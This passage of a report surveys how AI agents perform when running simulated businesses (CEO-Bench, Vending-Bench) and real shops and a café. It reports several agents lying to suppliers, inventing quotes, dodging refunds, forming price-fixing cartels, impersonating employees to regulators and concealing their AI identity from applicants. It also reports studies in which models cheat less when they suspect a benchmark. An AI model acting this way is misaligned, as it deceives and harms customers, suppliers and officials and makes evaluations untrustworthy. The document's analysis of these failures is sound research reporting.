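
The July 2026 revision still reported only these models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newest, came out in September 2025, more than a year before Skyfall launched Steve, so the scores are a poor guide to what current LLMs can do.

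According to the paper's summary, experts outperformed AI by "11.4x" on easy and "15.3x" on medium. The first figure is 100 divided by GPT-5's score of 8.80, and the second is 100 divided by 6.52, its medium score after practice. Without practice, the gap on medium would be 22.5 times. GPT-5's scores varied widely between games, and chance could account for its improvement after practice.

The human scores used as the ceiling came from an online leaderboard. People could replay the same layouts and share strategies, and they typically did best after five or six complete games, while the LLMs had never seen the layouts. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues acknowledged that the human scores were an "aspirational upper bound", not a direct comparison. A beginner with only the manual might also score far below 100%. Results in such tests depend a good deal on which people the LLMs are compared with.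 On Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, LLMs had already beaten the only human participant.

The agents could also see only their five most recent actions and the state of the park at each, whereas a person can remember the whole game. In *Can current AI systems actually run a business?*, which presented the game on the forum Hacker News, Skyfall AI wrote that it had "intentionally stacked" the test in favour of the models, with full documentation, a practice mode and several ways of prompting them. The short memory worked against them. A harness that kept better records might have raised the scores without any world model.

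### How the models failed

Most of the LLMs planned badly for the later part of the game. On medium difficulty, they often paid to unlock the second level of roller coaster, which cost too much to build. The models other than GPT-5 unlocked it in 14 games but built it in only one. They almost never researched better janitors or mechanics, while expert players usually unlocked at least the second level of everything. GPT-5 did better partly because it kept expanding the park until profits could pay for research.

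On medium, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro waited on more than 40% of their turns, compared with 2.65% for GPT-5. Waiting to save money can make sense, but Gemini and Grok 4 tended to build a small park and then wait until they could afford a single piece of research.

The models also placed rides badly, spreading them out, grouping identical ones together, and ignoring the water that makes nearby rides more exciting. The researchers replaced the LLM's choice of location with a short rule: build close to the entrance and existing buildings, put rides near water, and put shops such as souvenir stands beside busy paths. Averaging the park values they published gives GPT-5 about 15% with this rule, up from 8.80%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 5%, up from 2.28%. Nearly all of GPT-5's gain came from one of the three layouts.

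Practice before the scored games rarely helped. Each agent could spend 100 days in a version of the game where it could give itself money, unlock research and undo actions, and it wrote notes to use later. Many of the notes repeated the manual or recorded details that applied to only one day.

Others mistook a coincidence for a cause. In one case, GPT-5 put more cash in a cash machine, saw the park's rating rise the next day, and noted that well-stocked machines support the rating. The researchers pointed out that ratings can swing on their own, because a dirty park attracts fewer guests, who leave less litter, and the cleaner park then gets a better rating. A real business has similar swings, so an AI that credits each improvement to its latest action will learn many false rules.

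More practice did not solve the problem. In preliminary tests, gains levelled off and then reversed as the notes grew longer and began to repeat or contradict each other. Newer models may share this weakness. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published on 1 July, found little sign that AI systems learned from experience when they repeatedly played the complex board game Earthborne Rangers.

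### Planning with a perfect world model and a learned one

Skyfall's main argument is that an AI needs a world model to run a company. The researchers tested a version of that idea with GPT-5 Nano, a small, cheap relative of GPT-5 and one of the weakest players. On its own, GPT-5 Nano looked at the park and chose an action. With a world model, it planned first:

1. GPT-5 Nano proposed an action.
2. The world model predicted the state of the park after that action.
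3. GPT-5 Nano proposed an action for the predicted park, and the two continued in this way for four steps.
4. The planner repeated the process until it had five possible futures.
5. It took the first action from the future with the best result, then started again the next morning.

The researchers tried two world models. The first matched the game's workings exactly. The second used a method called WALL-E, in which an LLM predicts what will happen next. WALL-E gave the LLM five similar examples from earlier play and corrected its predictions with coded rules learned from such examples. The researchers tested WALL-E only on easy difficulty.

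| GPT-5 Nano's method | Score | Time per game | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, no world model | 0.29% | 22 minutes | $0.13 |
| Easy, learned world model | 0.06% | 7.6 hours | $7.22 |
| Easy, perfect world model | 0.96% | 3 hours | $3.78 |
| Medium, no world model | 0.44% | 42 minutes | $0.27 |
| Medium, perfect world model | 1.60% | 6.3 hours | $8.09 |

The perfect model more than tripled the score at both levels, even though the planner looked only four steps ahead. On medium, it also lifted GPT-5 Nano above Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 1.06% without a world model and cost $12.19 a game. This is good evidence for one part of Skyfall's argument, that accurate forecasts can improve an LLM's decisions in a business where the effects of those decisions are partly random.

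The results with the learned model show how much accuracy matters. Adding it cut GPT-5 Nano's score to about a fifth of what it achieved alone and cost about 55 times as much to run. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues concluded that using an LLM directly to predict random outcomes was ineffective.

A planner can do worse with a bad model than with none because it picks the plan with the best forecast, which may be the one with the largest error. Suppose five plans would each add $100 to the park's value, but the model's forecasts range from $40 to $160. The planner will choose the plan forecast to add $160. If the model regularly overestimates roller coasters, the planner will keep choosing them. Errors can also build up, because each prediction starts from the one before. If each prediction had an 80% chance of being right, four in a row would all be right only 41% of the time.

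Neither WALL-E's failure nor the perfect model's success shows how good Steve's forecasts are. Steve's code world model is a program, so WALL-E's failure may not apply to it. The perfect model used the park's actual rules, which the researchers had because they wrote them. At a real software business, Skyfall has to infer how customers behave from limited records, which is closer to the task that WALL-E failed.

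#### A better LLM helped more

The same results are less convenient for Skyfall when setups of similar cost are compared, because a better LLM scored much higher than a weaker one with a perfect world model. On easy, GPT-5 without a world model scored 8.80% at $3.75 a game, while GPT-5 Nano with a perfect world model scored 0.96% at $3.78. On medium, GPT-5 scored 4.44% at $8.36, and Nano with the world model scored 1.60% at $8.09.

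The short rule for placing buildings provided much of the benefit of the perfect world model and added almost nothing to the cost. On easy, GPT-5 Nano averaged about 0.74% with the rule and 0.96% with the perfect world model, based on the published park values. The scores varied too much for a precise comparison, but a few lines of practical knowledge may sometimes be better value than a simulator.

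The perfect model didn't help more partly because it could only evaluate the actions GPT-5 Nano proposed. If none of the five futures included research into better mechanics, planning could not reveal that the research was worthwhile. Looking four steps ahead would also miss most of the benefit of an investment that pays off after 20 days.

The paper reports world-model tests only for GPT-5 Nano, so Skyfall would still need to test a world model with a better LLM. If a perfect world model multiplied GPT-5's medium score by the same factor as GPT-5 Nano's, GPT-5 would reach about 16%. It might gain less, because it already avoids some of the mistakes that forecasts would catch, or more, because it would propose better plans.

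### Pasupalak's claim of success

Based on the first results, Skyfall AI asked in its Hacker News post why anyone would trust an LLM with a real company when it couldn't manage "a toy business".

By July 2026, Pasupalak described the game differently. He told Forbes, in remarks quoted by Gizmodo, that Skyfall had started with RollerCoaster Tycoon, a commercial theme-park game, and that the AI's "success" had made the team confident that it could run a simulated business. That same week, he told BetaKit that a paper he had co-authored on the limitations of LLMs in the game had partly inspired the company.

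Both statements could be true. The paper is mainly about other companies' LLMs, and Pasupalak may have meant a system that Skyfall built later. He may also have meant the commercial game RollerCoaster Tycoon, although BetaKit used that name for the paper's subject too, and Skyfall calls its own simulator "RollerCoaster Tycoon style".

But Skyfall has not published a score for such a system. Its October release compared one of its models, SKY-001, with other companies' AI on engineering design, not on running a park.

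The closest published result is for a small program that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning for up to 100 million turns. Simple rules chose its prices, stock orders and building locations. It scored 7.83% on easy and 2.08% on medium, ahead of every LLM except GPT-5. Those scores are impressive for a program that costs almost nothing to run, but they are far below the human ceiling. No real business could provide 100 million turns of training.

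Scoring Steve would be cheap, since the researchers spent about $1,500 on all the experiments in the paper. Skyfall would have to adapt Steve to theme parks, but could then run it with and without its world model, using the same LLM both times.

### Morpheus and learning that never resets

Morpheus, Skyfall's warehouse simulator, never resets, whereas the theme-park simulator starts afresh with each game. A summary from the technology site MarkTechPost, reposted on gmagazine, describes Morpheus's design and first results.

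Morpheus interrupts the warehouse's work with 11 kinds of failure, such as missing data. At set times, it also changes the level of demand and how often failures occur. The agent isn't told about these changes and has to work out from the results that its old approach is no longer suitable.

Skyfall's researchers first trained an LLM, Qwen3-14B, on examples of Gemini 3.1 Pro doing the work. Starting from that model, they compared four methods of further learning on allocating resources and on scheduling work whose effects appear later. One method, which protects earlier learning, earned the most reward when allocating resources for outgoing goods but the least when scheduling incoming goods. Two of the four methods generally adapted to the first set of conditions but not to later ones.

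All four methods ended far below the theoretical maximum of 0.50, which is unrealistic because, by the published formula, a warehouse could reach it only by spending nothing. The reward gives half its weight to avoiding failures, a quarter to keeping costs below plan and a quarter to the amount of work completed. A warehouse that had no failures, worked at full capacity and spent exactly what it planned would score 0.25. The failure to adapt to later conditions is therefore more informative than the distance from the maximum.

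In Skyfall AI's July release, Blumberg, the M13 partner, called Morpheus the industry's "first real test" of how well AI can reason about a complex business that keeps running. The results so far cover two of its five environments, and conditions change on a timetable rather than in response to the agent's decisions. Other simulators also change over time. *CEO-Bench* (2026), for example, simulates a company in a shifting economy.

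Skyfall uses Morpheus to develop its own models, and its investor NextView Ventures calls Morpheus the foundation for the business software Skyfall planned to release. But the published tests are about goods moving in and out of a warehouse. They don't include subscription prices or customers deciding whether to cancel, the things Steve most needs to predict.

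## How AI models do when they run simulated companies

*CEO-Bench*, a simulator from Princeton University, includes subscription prices and cancellations, which Skyfall's simulations leave out. An LLM agent spends 500 simulated days running NovaMind, an imaginary company that sells software by subscription. NovaMind starts with no customers and $1 million, and the agent's score is the company's cash on the last day. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

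### How NovaMind makes and loses money

The agent works through one simulated week at a time and can take any number of steps in each week. It has 34 tools for jobs such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding product development and negotiating with large customers. It uses them by writing short programs, and it can search a database of orders, payments and support tickets.

Each day, cash rises by the subscription payments that fall due and by any income from advertisements inside the product. It falls by the cost of servers, customers' computing, support, product development, research and advertising for new customers. The company pays many of these costs immediately, but the income they produce can take weeks to arrive.

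The delay makes it hard to tell a good decision from a bad one. Suppose the agent spends $60,000 on advertising and gains 1,000 customers who each pay $30 a month. The first payments bring in $30,000 whether or not the customers stay afterward. If 5% of them cancel at each renewal, the company recovers the $60,000 by the third payment. If half cancel each time, the payments shrink to $15,000, then $7,500, and never add up to $60,000.

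The agent can't look up how many customers will cancel. Customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price. Customers subscribe if the product is good enough for its price, and cancel at renewal if no plan still meets their standard. The agent has to infer these limits from sales, cancellations and complaints on a simulated social network.

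The limits also change as customers' tastes drift, the economy goes through good and bad periods, and competitors raise the quality that customers expect. Some of those increases are responses to the agent's own improvements, and they raise expectations by 20% to 50% of the total improvement it has made to the product. Competitors are slower to copy improvements aimed at one customer group. When the researchers removed the competition in a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the task became much easier.

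### Large profits and frequent bankruptcies

The researchers gave each of 16 LLMs three runs. This table shows nine of the LLMs and a fixed set of rules used as a baseline.

| Manager | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
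| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $44,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Bankrupt by day 160 | 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | Bankrupt by day 59 | 3 |
| Fixed rules | $15.8 million | – |

Twenty-five of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Thirteen of the 16 models never finished a run with more than the $1 million they started with. GPT-5.5 reached $6.58 million partway through but ended its best run with $33,000.

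Ranking models by their best run favours erratic ones, but someone who hands over a real company gets only one run. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies failed around day 190, so its average was about $3.8 million. Three runs are too few to compare the risk of bankruptcy. A model with an even chance of failing each time is as likely to fail once in three runs as twice, so Claude Fable 5 may be no safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

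Some of Fable 5's success may be due to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a June blog post about *CEO-Bench*, the researchers noted that one Fable 5 run stopped because of a refusal, and that refusals in the other two sometimes sent requests to Opus 4.8 instead. The July paper lists one bankruptcy for Fable 5 and does not repeat the note about refusals in its results.

Final cash also doesn't measure what the company is worth. Opus 4.8 built a large customer base early but had lost all of it by the middle of the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base fall to zero by day 420. Both scored well because they kept the cash, but neither had a business left to sell. Of the three profitable models, only Fable 5 still had customers in the final week. An owner who wants a lasting company, as Skyfall presumably does, would need a score that also counts future subscriptions.

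These are results for models available by July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer ones, which may do better.

### Why fixed rules beat every model

The rules that earned $15.8 million used no LLM while they ran. They kept prices and usage limits fixed, spent advertising and development money on a few customer groups, and adjusted server capacity based on recent use.

The researchers found the simple program's rules by trying a range of settings in the simulator and reporting the best. They could discard every simulated company that had pursued the wrong customers, whereas an LLM had to spend its company's money to find out which customers were worth pursuing. The results therefore don't show that a simple program manages better than an LLM.

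The result shows that a simple, steady plan could have made $15.8 million in this market, and that no LLM did as well in three attempts. To compare the plan and the LLMs fairly, the researchers could change the customers' preferences after choosing the plan's rules, then run both in the new market.

All the LLM runs used the same random seed, a number that determines the simulator's chance events. With the same seed, for example, market research always reveals new customer groups in the same order. Each model therefore had three attempts at much the same market, and a different market might have suited other models better. *YC-Bench*, in which agents run a simulated start-up for a year, managing employees and choosing contracts, tested each of its 12 models on three seeds.

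The Princeton researchers also loosely estimated that a company could earn at most about $2.2 billion in their simulator, assuming it sold to all 26 customer groups at the highest prices they would accept. Even a company run by the fixed rules earned less than 1% of that. This leaves plenty of room for improvement, but no manager who had to discover the customers' preferences could expect to get close to the maximum.

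### The models that wrote their own forecasts

Skyfall argues for a separate world model on the grounds that LLMs lack the causal logic of business. In *CEO-Bench*, the stronger LLMs supplied some of that logic by writing programs that forecast the company's finances. These programs were small world models written in code, though the harness had no world model built in.

On day 231 of its best run, Opus 4.8 grouped customers by their plan and how long they had subscribed, then estimated what share of each group would cancel at renewal. The estimates ranged from 3% to 100%. A single average would have made the next week's income look much safer or much worse than it was.

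On day 469, Fable 5 wrote a similar program to project its cash under several cancellation rates. Its central forecast was $12.60 million, and it finished with $12.63 million. It already had $12.59 million in the bank, which makes the forecast's accuracy less impressive.

A better test was how well the agents forecast their cash four weeks ahead, which they had to do every week. Over the first four weeks, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, three models that went bankrupt in every run.

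The two stronger models also spent more of their advertising money on the channel that worked best for each customer group. The researchers could measure this because they knew the true response rates, which the agents did not. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular groups, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20. Competitors find such improvements harder to copy, so spending more on them probably helped. But the researchers compared only a few models and did not force a weak one to spend its money the same way, so they can't tell how much of the gap between the models this spending explains.

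Fable 5 kept revising its plan late into the run. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first, then became more passive once it had a cash reserve. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, decided much earlier to cut spending and wait, and finished with $71,000. Some of the LLMs in Skyfall's theme park also waited too much.

#### How much the harness mattered

Running a company for 500 days produces far more text than fits in an LLM's context window. The researchers' harness therefore cleared the agent's history at the start of each simulated week, keeping only its instructions and a memory file the agent could edit. The researchers had tried two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and Pi, but found that neither handled such long runs reliably.

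The researchers then ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI make mainly for programming. Both models took far fewer steps per simulated day and did worse. They suspect that the harnesses' instructions, which were written for software engineering, caused this.

This supports Skyfall's decision to put so much work into a harness, since the same LLM can run a company well or badly depending on the software around it. A poor score may also be partly due to the harness. *CEO-Bench* would be a good way to compare Steve with a plain harness running the same LLM, because it works with any agent that can use a computer terminal, and NovaMind is much closer to the businesses Skyfall buys than a theme park is.

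### A year with a vending machine

The best-known simulated business is a smaller one, a vending machine. In February 2025, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) described a test in which an LLM agent orders the machine's stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Lukas Petersson runs Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures did not cluster around the point where the model's memory filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

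The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the agent $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent searches for suppliers, negotiates by email and moves stock from a storeroom to the machine. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week. Andon added problems it had met with real vending machines: suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The run ends if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

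The scores in this table are averages over five or six runs, rounded to the nearest $100, as of 24 September 2026. Several come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| LLM | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
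| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

Every model here ended with at least ten times its starting money, which suggests that staying organised for a year is no longer the main obstacle in a business this simple. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by haggling or switching suppliers. The better score is not always worth paying for. A year with GPT-6 Astra cost $810 in model fees, while GPT-6 Sol earned 93% as much for $104.

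The best LLMs beat the only person to take the original test, who finished with $844, according to IntuitionLabs. For the current version, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's score. That estimate assumes earnings of $206 a day for 302 days, which nobody has actually achieved. One person's result and an estimate aren't enough to tell how an ordinary shopkeeper would do, but Andon could find out by asking a few dozen people to take the test.

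### Lying, refusing refunds and fixing prices

Andon instructs the agent in Vending-Bench 2 to maximise its profits and warns that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance". Many models have pursued that goal dishonestly. Andon also runs an Arena version in which several agents operate machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other, but each agent gets its own score.

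Models often get prices wrong by mistake, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and had failed to get a discount. It told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. Grok 4.7 also invented quotes, and it wrote in its notes that it would hide duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods it had not paid for.

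Claude Opus 4.6 avoided paying refunds to customers and, at the end of the year, listed this among its successful strategies, according to the unofficial site Claude World. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655.

In the Arena, some models also agreed on prices with their competitors, which is illegal in most countries. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, although at one point it identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against it. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its rivals. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time.

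Dishonest models didn't consistently earn more than honest ones. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, and Andon Labs found no lies in its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 in the Arena despite paying far more in refunds. But Andon reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. These models differ in many ways besides honesty, so the scores can't show how honesty affects earnings. Andon could test that by giving one model the same task with and without an instruction not to deceive anyone.

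The simulator may also make lying more profitable than it would be in a real business. An LLM plays the suppliers, and the Princeton researchers criticise this design because an LLM can reward an agent's unrealistic promises. Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount by claiming to be a loyal customer who bought only from that supplier. A real wholesaler could check its own sales records, or ask for an invoice before matching a rival's price.

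The lies in the supplier emails would be harder for a system such as Steve to prevent. A spending limit wouldn't stop an agent from inventing a quote, because the lie lowers the purchase price. The policy engine would need to check whether the claims in an email are true, and Skyfall has not described it doing that.

### Whether the models knew it was a simulation

Some of the models wrote that they were in a simulation and used this as an excuse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Fable 5 also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". In a separate set of Andon's business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap that large would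 arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

If a model misbehaves because it has classified its setting as a simulation where nobody can be hurt, the simulation exaggerates how badly it would treat real customers. Petersson argues, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, that detecting the simulation does not make the conduct safe. One reason to agree is that a model can mistake a real business for a simulation. An agent that has learned to treat strange suppliers as part of a test might treat a real supplier the same way.

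Awareness of being tested can also make a model look better than it is. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. These were quick tests with one rather obvious temptation, and running a business is a different task. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a newer model that behaves well in a simulation will be as honest outside it.

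Anthropic also found signs in its own audits that a model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) noted that these signs appeared in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those for Opus 5. Cheema objected that Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse.

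A model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect its business decisions as well as its honesty. Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon's findings. The model recalled details from the benchmark's paper, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and doubted that its trading partners were real. It also haggled weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the test does include dishonest suppliers. But an overly suspicious manager will miss good deals, and the low score may be a poor guide to how the model would trade if it believed the business was real.

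### What simulated and live companies can each show

The 48 runs of *CEO-Bench* covered about 45 years of simulated business, and the best run by Fable 5 cost $265 in fees. Simulation lets researchers measure how often AI bankrupts a company without bankrupting 25 real ones, which nobody could afford. They can also restart a simulated company with one thing changed, as Skyfall did with its theme park.

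A simulation also lets researchers check an agent's decisions against the correct answers. The Princeton researchers could see whether an agent had chosen the best advertising channel, even when sales were rising for some other reason. At a real company, nobody knows the true response rate, so it can take months to tell whether a manager is good or just lucky.

*CEO-Bench* reduces the product to a single number for quality, because its creators had found no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for changing a product. An agent can spend money to raise that number, but it can't discover that customers want a different product, which may be the most valuable thing a small software company learns. The simulator also omits security, fundraising and legal compliance, so doing well in it doesn't show whether an agent could handle a data breach.

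NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers, whereas Skyfall buys businesses that already have customers, old code and several years of records. Those records could make Steve's job easier, but existing customers have habits and expectations that nobody has written down, and a change that looks harmless in the data may drive them away.

Profits in a simulation have not carried over reliably to real trading. Six months after the first Vending-Bench paper described models that usually made a profit, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents running real vending machines had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* later had newer models start real online businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reported that all 15 lost money in that time.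 That is too short a time to judge a new business, but the agents did have to find customers who were free to ignore them.

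## Real shops and start-ups run by AI agents

Agents have run a few real businesses for much longer than 77 hours. Anthropic started with a shop in its own office, and Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a boutique and a café. The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a whole start-up with agents.

| Business | Who set it up | LLM | Period | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About a month in spring 2025 | Lost money |
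| Office shop, second phase | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Results published December 2025 | Losing weeks became rare |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | From April 2026 | $100,000 fell to $61,200 by August |
| Andon Café, Stockholm | Andon Labs | Gemini, then GPT-5.5 | From April 2026 | 300,000 kronor fell to 18,486 by June |
| HurumoAI | Evan Ratliff | – | 2025 | – |

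All of these businesses started from nothing, unlike the ones Skyfall bought. Rocketable, a start-up with nearly the same plan as Skyfall's, also wants to own the software products it automates.

### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude, under the name Claudius, ran a shop made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over the messaging platform Slack. Nearly all of the customers worked at Anthropic.

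Andon's staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler, without telling Claudius, whose email tool couldn't send real emails.

The shop lost money, and its value fell most sharply because of metal cubes. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others made similar requests. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs, then sold the cubes for less than it had paid. A customer also offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, but Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

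Claudius did not reliably learn from its mistakes. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when staff were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon employee called Sarah. After a real employee objected, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then noticed the date, invented a meeting in which Anthropic's security team blamed its behaviour on an April Fool's joke, and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

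#### The second phase

Anthropic concluded that better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures. It described its attempt in a follow-up with the same main title, *Project Vend* (2025).

Besides newer models, Anthropic gave Claudius a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered. Anthropic told it to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic, and Anthropic considered this procedure one of its most effective changes.

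Claudius also got two AI colleagues. Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise, much of which sold at a decent profit. Seymour Cash was the chief executive, whose job was to set targets and stop the giveaways.

Seymour Cash was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, and the number of free items halved. But it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It also made an arithmetic error in a message that put revenue at $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Anthropic thought the business may have started to make money despite having Seymour Cash as its chief executive.

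The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Over the same period, Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions, and its employees began to tire of haggling. The report doesn't separate the effects of these changes or state whether computing costs were deducted from the profits.

Claudius also remained easy to fool. The two agents were ready to agree to a fixed price for a January delivery of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius offered another employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

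Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs took a much more optimistic view by June 2026. Looking back over a year, he told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better."

### Andon's boutique in San Francisco

Andon Market opened on 1 April 2026. Andon signed a three-year lease and put an agent called Luna in charge of setting up a shop there and running it at a profit. Luna had a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and access to the internet. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras.

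Thirteen days after the opening, Luna wrote in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing and that it made dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. A New York Times report from the same month, carried in The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), described empty front windows, no price tags, seemingly random stock and many candles. SFGATE found no customers when it visited, according to Slashdot's September summary.

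By the middle of August the balance had fallen by $38,800, to $61,200. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reported that Petersson blamed Luna's lenient management. If the rent comes out of Luna's budget, that can be only part of the explanation. The lease costs $7,500 a month, or nearly $34,000 over four and a half months, so even a stricter manager would have needed far more customers.

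The best-documented decision at the shop is the dismissal of an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training. Andon eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and reconsider. According to Ynetnews, Luna still recommended a formal warning at first, and only later recommended that the company "part ways" with the employee. People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

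Headlines presented this as an AI firing a human, and The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes Andon saying it knew of no earlier case. But Andon also wrote that "we had to remind her to act". One of the remaining employees told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his manager was "a damn near non-entity". He worried more that the shop wasn't making money.

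Luna also hid from some job applicants that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of recruiting them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Andon's agent in Stockholm disclosed this in the first line of its job advertisement.

### The café in Stockholm

That agent, Mona, has run Andon Café since it opened in mid-April 2026, at first using Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Baristas made the coffee and took instructions over Slack.

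Mona ordered supplies badly. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a few staff, and on some days it failed to order bread, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of 120 eggs that arrived at the café, which had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas kept a "Hall of Shame" shelf for Mona's odder purchases.

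PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported sales of 44,000 kronor in two weeks, or about 3,100 a day. More seriously, it also reported that Mona had impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

The boom did not last. In June, a screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left of the starting 300,000 (about $28,000), according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). In May, PBS had reported an original budget of just over $21,000 and said that much of the spending went on one-off set-up costs. Andon may have added money in between, or the two outlets may have calculated the budget differently.

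The café's results are worse in the most recent account, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), published on 12 November. The café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days Mona's computing costs at least as much as the café takes in. Even at 100 kronor each, ten sales would bring in less than a third of the daily takings in the first two weeks. Many early customers probably came to see an AI café and had no reason to return.

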